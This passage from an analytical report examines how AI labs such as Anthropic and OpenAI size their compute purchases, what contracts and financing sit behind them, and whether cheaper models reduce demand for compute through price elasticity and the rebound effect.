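Suppose capacity costs $1 a unit in advance and the lab can resell what it doesn't need for $0.40, so it loses o = $0.60 on each extra unit. If it can always rent more at short notice for $1.50, each unit it is short costs it an extra u = $0.50, and the ratio u / (u + o) is 0.50 / 1.10, or about 0.45. If nobody has capacity to rent and each missing unit costs the lab $2 of profit, the ratio is 2 / 2.60, or about 0.77.

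The table shows the orders these ratios imply for a lab whose median demand forecast is 100 units. Demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 50 and 200 units in the narrow forecast, and between 25 and 400 in the wide one. Both forecasts are lognormal, so demand is as likely to be double the median as half of it.

| If the lab runs short | u | o | Ratio | Order, narrow forecast | Order, wide forecast |
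|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can rent more at $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 | 0.45 | 92 | 85 |
| It loses the sale | $2.00 | $0.60 | 0.77 | 167 | 278 |

Two labs with the same forecast can therefore place very different orders if they disagree about whether chips will be available at short notice, and the difference grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. A lab that correctly chooses the ratio of 0.45 should expect to run short 55 percent of the time, so a shortage does not prove that it ordered badly.

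A research programme reduces the cost of buying too much or too little capacity, because the lab can use spare chips for experiments and take chips back when customers need them. If a spare unit is worth $0.80 in research and taking a unit from research at short notice loses $1.20 of research, then u and o are both $0.20 and the lab should order its middle forecast.

The formula also gives every dollar of loss the same weight, although a large enough loss would put the company out of business. Suppose a lab with $5 billion of revenue, close to Anthropic's $4.59 billion in 2025, orders $40 billion of capacity and needs only $15 billion of it. If it resells the rest at 40 cents on the dollar, it loses $15 billion, three times its revenue when it placed the order. A small company that can't be sure of raising that much from investors should order less than the formula suggests.

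### Anthropic's caution and OpenAI's memo

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's smaller orders as a way to limit risk. In December 2025, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, he told a New York Times conference that some players were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless chances. In February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that other companies seemed not to understand the risks they were taking because they had not "written down the spreadsheet".

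OpenAI answered in April 2026 with a memo to its investors under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". It put its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and planned to have 30 itself by 2030. Kim reports that OpenAI had already identified more than 8 of those 30 gigawatts and had a prospective source for another 14. OpenAI wrote that Amodei's caution "looks less like discipline and more like underestimating how fast demand would arrive", as quoted by Quartz.

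OpenAI had much to gain from this argument. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and Anthropic's share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40 percent while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27 percent. OpenAI still led in compute, and it needed investors to believe that the lead would matter because it planned to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centres by the end of the decade. The 1.4 gigawatt figure is also a competitor's estimate.

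Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic had more capacity for its size than OpenAI, with about 0.3 gigawatts for each billion dollars of 2025 revenue compared with about 0.15 for OpenAI. OpenAI's many free users make its capacity even tighter. Anthropic ran short because its run-rate revenue more than tripled between December and April, which hardly any reasonable forecast from early 2025 would have allowed for.

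OpenAI's larger orders didn't protect it from shortages either. Two weeks before the memo, it had announced that it was closing Sora, partly for lack of chips, and in September it stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers. The memo also referred investors to an analysis in the newsletter Stratechery, in which Ben Thompson raised the possibility that Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to a few partner companies because it lacked capacity. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is limiting a model for lack of capacity or for security reasons, as OpenAI's own Astra release later showed.

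Still, the memo was right that demand had grown faster than Anthropic planned for. Anthropic responded by citing a statement from its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom for roughly 3.5 gigawatts. That capacity was due to start arriving in 2027, too late to help customers who were hitting limits in April.

### Renting from a rival

Anthropic went to SpaceX for chips that year, even though SpaceX makes Grok, a competitor to Claude. The first agreement, in May, covered more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Verdict. Anthropic soon extended it to a second site, Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next Grok model. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If that is right, Colossus 1 alone added about a fifth.

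The rent, agreed until May 2029, is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, about twice Anthropic's compute bill for 2025. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged their arrangement several times. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Its payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That is $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter.

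Most of the $120.5 billion is optional. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. If it gave notice at the end of March, it would pay until the end of June, or about $22 billion for the seven months from December at the full rate. The right to leave greatly changes how much capacity a lab should order. Suppose a lab could hand back capacity it doesn't need after paying a tenth of the price. Then o would fall from $0.60 to $0.10, and the ratio would rise from 0.45 to 0.83 even for a lab that can rent more at $1.50, which would justify ordering enough for a boom.

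But SpaceX has the same right. If it wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that normally takes a year or more to order. SpaceX is both a competitor and one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, and the terms let it leave when the chips are worth most.

### The contracts in Anthropic's filing

The other large deals bind Anthropic much more tightly. Tom's Hardware collected their terms from the October filing.

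| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased Google TPU chips) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
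| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a site in time |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125bn to $150bn, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

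Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, but it pays Nscale only as Nscale delivers capacity. The capacity it can leave most easily is mostly Nvidia hardware, from SpaceX and to some extent Lambda, while it is committed to the Google and Amazon chips for years. This mix makes sense for a company that is sure of some demand and unsure of the rest, but only if the Google and Amazon commitments are no larger than the demand Anthropic can count on.

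Anthropic quickly abandoned its caution. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. It then signed about $245 billion in new minimums, this time including leases. Under the model, Anthropic had reason to order more because its forecast had risen and because it had learned in the spring how hard it is to find chips at short notice.

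Actual spending shows the same change. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI was still the bigger buyer in 2026. It committed to spend about $50 billion that year, while Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's commitments at figures from about $417 billion to $895 billion. The lower figures come from *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak), *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and a Reuters report described in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK). Anthropic left its own total blank in October and supplied it on 2 November in an amended filing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026)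 and *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* (The Standard) cover.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | Yeni Şafak | Firm obligations to rent chips and servers since late 2025 |
| $447.5bn | Amended filing, in The Standard | The part of the $895.4bn that falls before the end of 2030 |
| $475bn | Kahn | Cloud contracts, without chip leases |
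| $518bn | Reuters, in IBTimes UK | An earlier confidential draft, for about a decade |
| $637bn | Sum of the first seven rows of the contract table | Named deals with a stated dollar amount |
| $782bn to $807bn | Tom's Hardware | The same deals plus the estimates for AMD and future TPUs |
| $895.4bn | Amended filing, in Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |

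Much of the disagreement disappears when only firm obligations are counted. Reuters said that about 80 percent of the $518 billion it counted was payable whatever happened. That comes to $414 billion, almost the same as Yeni Şafak's figure.

The amended filing's total is $258 billion larger than the sum of the seven named deals. The difference probably includes data centre leases and smaller contracts that Anthropic had mentioned in October without describing. The Google commitment also rose to $121.3 billion within a week. Anthropic estimates another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment, which the $895.4 billion excludes, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The AMD deal and the future TPU capacity add up to about that much. The total would therefore be more than $1 trillion if counted on the same basis as the widely quoted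 $807 billion.

AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a post on an investment adviser's blog, reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. That leaves about $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily get out of.

The timing of the payments matters more to Anthropic's survival than their total. Of the $447.5 billion, about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, which is 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. The rest falls due over the following 39 months, at about $116 billion a year. Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. To keep that share, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year towards the end of the decade.

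### Slower growth and customers who can leave

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion in the spring of 2026, then to $17.0 billion in the July–September quarter, slightly above the $16.8 billion in early press reports. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

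The loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Short-term capacity made up half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. At its May price, the SpaceX lease would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, so it may account for most of the short-term spending if Anthropic counts a contract with a 90-day exit as short-term. Anthropic hasn't said how large a premium it pays for short-term capacity. If the premium was 50 percent, as in the example, buying the same capacity in advance would have saved about $1.7 billion, three times the operating loss. The Tribune reports that Anthropic says in the filing that it expects its use of short-term compute "to continue to increase in the near term".

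Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.71. Weakening demand could cause that, but so could higher chip prices. At a 50 percent premium, the $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought in advance, so Anthropic had the equivalent of $8.2 billion of ordinary compute. That is 48 percent more than the $5.6 billion it spent in the second quarter, and revenue grew by 47 percent, as would be expected of a lab that sells everything it can produce. The match is partly luck, because the premium is a guess and the second quarter must have included some short-term capacity too. It also doesn't show how Anthropic divided the new chips between customers and research. But it does mean that the slowdown doesn't prove customers were losing interest.

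October's figures didn't settle the question. Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached about $81 billion at the end of the month, up $10 billion from September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. That is growth of 14 percent a month, or 48 percent a quarter if sustained, which is about as fast as over the summer. At that pace, Anthropic would reach the $200 billion in seven or eight months, years before it needs to. If growth keeps slowing, it will have much less time to spare.

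Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and many of their contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, the revenue that customers have contracted for but Anthropic has not yet earned. Anthropic's own commitments in the amended filing are more than 80 times as large.

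So far customers have stayed, and the group that was already buying a year earlier now spends about nine times as much. But more than 80 percent of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so revenue may depend on Anthropic continuing to release models that people prefer. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums. This lowers its margin but gives it demand it can count on, which makes its own minimum commitments for computing capacity less risky.

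Anthropic could survive a halt in growth, but a fall in revenue, for instance from a price war, would be much harder to absorb. If revenue stayed at $81 billion while compute obligations rose to $116 billion a year, Anthropic would fall short by about $50 billion a year before paying its staff. It would have only about $66 billion to pay for compute, assuming partner fees and marketing still took 19% of revenue, as they did in the first half of the year. The $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover that shortfall for about two and a half years. Anthropic could also end the SpaceX lease, which would cut its obligations by up to $37 billion a year.

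### Whether lenders will keep paying

A lab with good forecasts can still fail to get capacity if nobody will finance it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this on a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for the programme, most of it before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly.

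About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.

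The interest rates show how much the lenders trusted Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when labs deploy more TPUs, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent. Another $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and is repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. The 2.75-point difference also reflects the order of repayment, so Broadcom's support is worth at most that much, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

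The data centres have a similar structure. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of computing power. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its support at the Lake Mariner site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders there still charge 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI attributes to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

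Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The best evidence for this is the $4.5 billion of debt that Broadcom doesn't back, because those lenders rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks. But that is only about 13 percent of the TPU debt, and the rest depends on Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips would cost up to $690 billion, and if Broadcom backed the same share of that, its exposure could approach $580 billion. Epoch AI doesn't show that suppliers could give guarantees on that scale.

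Stock investors have been at least as willing as lenders to provide money. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November, above the range it had first set, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Existing shareholders also planned to sell in the offering, so Anthropic may not have received the full amount.

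AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. Almost all of them sell Anthropic chips or capacity, so some of that money will come back to them as payment. Owning shares gives these suppliers a reason to keep Anthropic supplied, but if Anthropic failed, Google, for example, would lose as a shareholder, a supplier and a guarantor.

The Standard reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing, warns it may not receive some of its contracted capacity if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips. The partners would find it hardest to borrow after a general fall in demand for AI. The racks securing their loans would also be worth least then, because other labs would be trying to get rid of their own.

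## Whether cheaper models reduce the need for compute

Each generation of models does the same work with less computing, which makes that work cheaper. Anthropic and OpenAI still plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing capacity by the end of the decade. If customers' use grew more slowly than efficiency, the labs would have ordered too much. But new models can also finish jobs that no earlier model could, which increases the number of tasks.

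### How a saving turns into extra use

Suppose a lab cuts the compute it needs per token to a fraction k of the old amount and lowers its price in the same proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is e, customers buy k^(−e) times as many tokens as before, and total compute changes by the factor

k · k^(−e) = k^(1−e).

| Elasticity e | Tokens used when k = 0.5 | Total compute when k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
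| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Economists call the extra use the rebound effect. At e = 0.5 the lab saves 29 percent of its compute instead of 50, so the rebound cancels about two fifths of the saving. Above e = 1 the rebound is larger than the saving and total compute rises. This is Jevons's paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient coal engines had increased coal consumption.

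The Jevons paradox fails when demand is inelastic, and it can fail even when demand is elastic. Suppose compute per token halves, but the lab keeps part of the saving as profit and the price falls only to 0.71 of its old level. At a price elasticity of 1.5, total compute then falls to 0.84 of its old level. Tokens may also be a small part of what a task costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which considers the use of AI to evaluate work, argues that demand depends on the total cost of a usable evaluation, including integration and review. Suppose a task needs $1 of tokens and $9 of an employee's time for checking. Halving both compute per token and the token price makes the task 5 percent cheaper. Even if each 1 percent fall in the cost of the task brought 3 percent more tasks, the number of tasks would rise by only 17 percent, and total compute would fall to 0.58 of its old level.

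A lab that is turning customers away can use the chips freed by a more efficient model without cutting its price. If it has 100 units of compute and customers at the current price want tokens that take 150 units to serve, no chips will sit idle unless it cuts compute per token by more than a third.

New ability is a separate factor in the formula. If a better model would multiply demand by A at an unchanged price, total compute is multiplied by A · k^(1−e). With k and e both at 0.5, compute rises if A is above 1.41. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that lower prices can themselves shift demand in this way, because developers respond to cheap tokens by building more elaborate agents. A study of existing software would miss that response.

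*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that demand from reasoning models is virtually unbounded because more compute keeps improving the answer. But customers must also think the improvement is worth paying for, and sometimes there is no improvement. A Deloitte executive who tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release said that a low thinking setting matched the higher ones on consulting analysis with half the output, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

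### Estimates of the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of how much the use of a model responds to its price. It uses data from OpenRouter, where many companies host the same open-weight model and change their prices independently. The paper's preferred estimate compares daily changes in price and use across the hosts of one model, which largely holds quality fixed. The estimated elasticity is just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%.

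That figure probably overstates how much total use responds to price, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model. This is why Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the market. They acknowledge that they can't fully rule out prices responding to demand. However, day-to-day price changes give companies no time to build new products around cheaper tokens, so the long-run elasticity could be higher.

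*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more, an elasticity of about 0.06. But good models tend to be both expensive and popular, so comparing different models hides much of the effect of price.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) uses a sample of Anthropic's API traffic, sorted by type of work. In the raw data, tasks that cost 1 percent more were 3 percent more common, although a higher price should reduce use. After controls for the characteristics of each task, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use. The report calls the exercise preliminary, and since adding controls reversed the sign of the result, better controls could change it again. Some tasks also cost more because they need more tokens, which is different from a higher price per token.

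In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi runs an independent regression on OpenRouter data and finds a price elasticity of almost exactly one. Price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a model's volume.

| Source | Comparison | Elasticity | Compute after k halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models on OpenRouter | About 0.06 | 0.52 |
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* | Different tasks on Anthropic's API | 0.29 | 0.61 |
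| whoisnnamdi | Models on OpenRouter | About 1 | 1.00 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model, day by day | Just above 1 | Slightly above 1, if it held for the whole market |

None of these estimates implies a large increase in compute from lower prices alone. The two lowest deserve the least weight because they do the least to hold quality fixed.

Between 27 July and 14 August 2026, OpenAI sold the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, at large discounts, while the top version, Sol, stayed at list price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol. Sol serves as a rough control group because the news about GPT-5.6 affected all three versions.

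During the same weeks OpenAI also made permanent price cuts of 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. If those were the only price changes, the elasticity would be 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra. The temporary discounts presumably went deeper, which would lower both numbers. Both elasticities are also for single models, and OpenRouter found that most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other labs. It later described most of the increase as a mixture of new tokens and share taken from competitors, without separating the two. Just over two-thirds of the users who had tried a discounted model did not keep using it, so some of the increase was a response to the temporary discounts.

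### Better models at the same price

Price can't explain much of the growth on OpenRouter during 2025, because the average price developers paid hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues put it at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout the year. Developers were getting more capable models for the same money. On an index of test scores, the median token came from a model rated 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. In a later article on the same market, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the economists conclude that firms use falling prices to buy better AI, "not just cheaper" AI.

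Sellers' pricing encourages customers to move to the newest model. Closed models mostly keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, and a new version tends to launch at its predecessor's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did. A customer who always uses the newest model therefore usually pays the same price per token.

New models also differ in how much use they add. Anthropic's Sonnet models mainly took demand from earlier Sonnet models, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately taking users from other models. Their growth suggests new demand, but both were cheap and capable enough, so price and quality again changed together.

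Subscriptions make it easier to separate growth in usage from the effect of lower prices, because a subscriber within the limits pays nothing for an extra token. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites OpenAI's finding that output tokens grew about fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026 at firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise. A lower token price can't have caused this growth. Better models, habit and new agent features could all have contributed, and firms that bought early are probably more eager to use AI than the average firm. Each token may also have taken less compute by March 2026.

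### How fast the cost of a task falls

Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary widely because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that reach a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price per token doesn't include how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a whole test. They multiplied the tokens the model used by the lowest price on offer, for models and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The tests covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and real software bugs. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, they estimated that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Including all the other models cut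 the decline by almost half, and the estimate for software rests on only 21 data points.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of that decline to cheaper hardware and part to competition, which squeezes profit margins. They attribute the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed. This lowers the threshold for a rebound when compute is measured in operations or H100-equivalents. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold while operations per task fall threefold, use has to triple to keep total operations level, which requires an elasticity of only 0.5 to 0.7. Measured in spending, the threshold stays close to one because the chips also get cheaper.

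The cost of running the best available model, by contrast, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned for longer. A lab's bill therefore depends on how many tasks customers move to the best model. If the old tasks become five times cheaper and a task on the best model costs three times the old average, spending stays level when about 29 percent of tasks move. If the old tasks become ten times cheaper and a task on the best model costs 18 times the old average, 5 percent is enough. Real customers may spend less than these tests suggest, since developers often run tests at settings that few people would choose for daily work.

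Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by looking at the whole market instead of only its lowest prices. He matched 21,024 posted prices to model capability scores based on public tests and estimated how the price of constant capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. That price fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval 10 to 59), while the posted prices of individual models fell by only 7 percent. Nearly all of the decline came in 2025, in steps when new models entered the market, and the estimated price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Leaving out six tests that may have leaked into training data makes the estimated decline slower still.

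The price per completed task matters more to a lab, but Zhu reaches no conclusion about it. He withdrew an earlier result because it applied token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month. All his intervals now include zero. Epoch AI estimates that the lowest price of completing a task at a given level has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023, but Zhu can't test this because his per-task data includes only 14 of the 87 models behind the estimate.

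Token prices are a poor guide to compute use. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token rates, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra in July 2026, it said it was passing on efficiency gains (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models, so compute per token may not have fallen as much as the prices did.

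### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic cut prices and improved quality when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that prices fell 20 percent for input and output tokens and 60 percent for reading from the cache. The cache price matters most for a coding agent, which mostly rereads its own history. The table applies both price lists to the average coding session described earlier, without the surcharge for writing to the cache.

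| Average coding session | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History read from the cache | 12.32 million | $6.16 | $2.46 |
| New input | 0.55 million | $2.75 | $2.20 |
| Output | 0.04 million | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Total | | $9.91 | $5.46 |

The session becomes 45 percent cheaper even if the new model uses as many tokens. A job that does not use the cache becomes only 20 percent cheaper, and would need a quarter fewer tokens to reach Anthropic's 40 percent. One early tester saw a much larger reduction in tokens on an audit of a 200,000-line codebase, where Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many as the new model (Help Net Security), but testers quoted at a launch are seldom typical. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the 40 percent saving holds at the default effort setting and that the model costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort. A customer who turns up the effort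 because the model is cheaper can therefore use up the whole saving on the same task.

Anthropic also passed some of the saving on to subscribers, who don't pay by the token. It raised their five-hour limits on the day of the release and let them reset their limits once before 22 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. The rebound in use could begin at once among subscribers who had been hitting their limits.

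Anthropic's figures on heavier use mostly cover the months before the price cut. Between March and September, the context that Claude Code processed per request grew 2.6-fold, model calls per instruction rose by more than 40 percent, and the time the model worked on each instruction grew 3.3-fold. Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas* notes that Anthropic gave no sample size or method. The figures still suggest that tokens per task were rising quickly while the Opus price did not change.

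The effect of the release on use has to be inferred from revenue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about 14 percent in October, roughly the pace of the summer. If half of its revenue had come from work that moved to Opus 5.5 and became 40 percent cheaper, then with a demand elasticity of 0.5, revenue from that work would have fallen by 23 percent and total revenue by 11 percent, nearly cancelling a normal month's growth. Growth didn't slow that way, so either use rose about as fast as prices fell, or much less than half of the revenue moved. But Opus 5.5 was also a better model, and Anthropic was receiving new chips after having to turn customers away, so one month of revenue can't isolate the effect of the lower price.

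### The case for saturation

Customers may have a fixed budget. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens whatever they cost has an elasticity of exactly one, the figure whoisnnamdi found. Its spending would grow only when its managers raised the budget. Axios reported in July that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price, and Meta had by then begun planning token budgets for its staff.

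Routine work also doesn't need the best model. In December 2025, nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models rated about 0.6 or lower on the index Demirer and colleagues used, when the best scored above 0.7. If companies send more of their work to small models, token counts can rise sharply while compute grows little. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel in which OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15 percent. If list prices roughly follow compute, processing nearly twice as many tokens took only about 15 percent more compute.

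Open-weight models could push further in this direction because they cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. But their share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December, so many developers evidently think closed models are worth the higher price.

Cheaper tokens also do little to increase use when an employee has to check everything an agent produces, because the employee's time limits the number of tasks. This limit seems to be loosening in coding, where Anthropic says interruptions of Claude Code fell by 68 percent between March and September. Companies may also hand the checking to other models. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* hypothesises that cheap machine evaluation will lead organisations to evaluate many things they never checked before, which would use more compute. That depends on organisations trusting the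 evaluator, and professional rules in law or medicine may not allow them to rely on one.

Firms are slow to adopt new tools for reasons unrelated to price. Peterson argues that heavy use grows only as customers connect models to their systems and redesign their work, and notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to help with this. A lab would be unlikely to spend that money if lower prices were enough to increase use. Slow adoption delays demand without capping it, but a two-year delay would be serious for a company that has promised to pay for chips in the meantime.

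Subscriptions may saturate sooner. At Peterson's prices, 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in about $53 billion a year. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscriptions and 9 million business seats. Even $53 billion is less than Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October, so further growth on the scale the labs expect has to come mainly from agents billed by the token.

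Cheaper models reduce the need for inference compute only if usage grows by a smaller factor than operations per task fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall at least fivefold a year and that algorithmic gains cut operations per task threefold. If prices fall fivefold and the price elasticity of demand is 0.06, the lowest of the estimates, total compute would fall to 0.37 of its level in a year, all else equal. To offset that, demand at unchanged prices would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. With an elasticity of 0.29 it would have to grow 1.9-fold, and with an elasticity of one it would not have to grow at all.

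Token use among ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew fourfold in nine months, well above all of these rates, though growth in tokens is not the same as growth in compute, and those customers are only part of the market. If growth dropped below the required rate, the labs could still use the spare chips immediately. Anthropic uses at most 27 percent of its compute to serve paying customers, so a 29 percent fall in the compute needed to serve them would free at most about 8 percent of the total, which its researchers could quickly put to work.

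## Whether supply can keep up with demand to 2030

Whether the labs stay short of chips also depends on how fast the world adds them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), published in May in an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens roughly tenfold. The newsletter gives its authors' views, not those of Epoch AI as a whole.

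### How Epoch AI measured supply

The estimate starts from the tokens per second that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the predecessor of K3, whose design is public. At the end of 2025 there were about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which work in racks of 72 and together made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

A rack first reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and memory speed limits decoding. For a batch of B users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, a GB200 rack needs about 1.5B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory traffic. The 869 milliseconds is the time it takes to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times, once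 for each token of the answer, and the whole batch shares that cost. Because a rack can do arithmetic for one batch while it moves data for another, the slower of the two sets the time:

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

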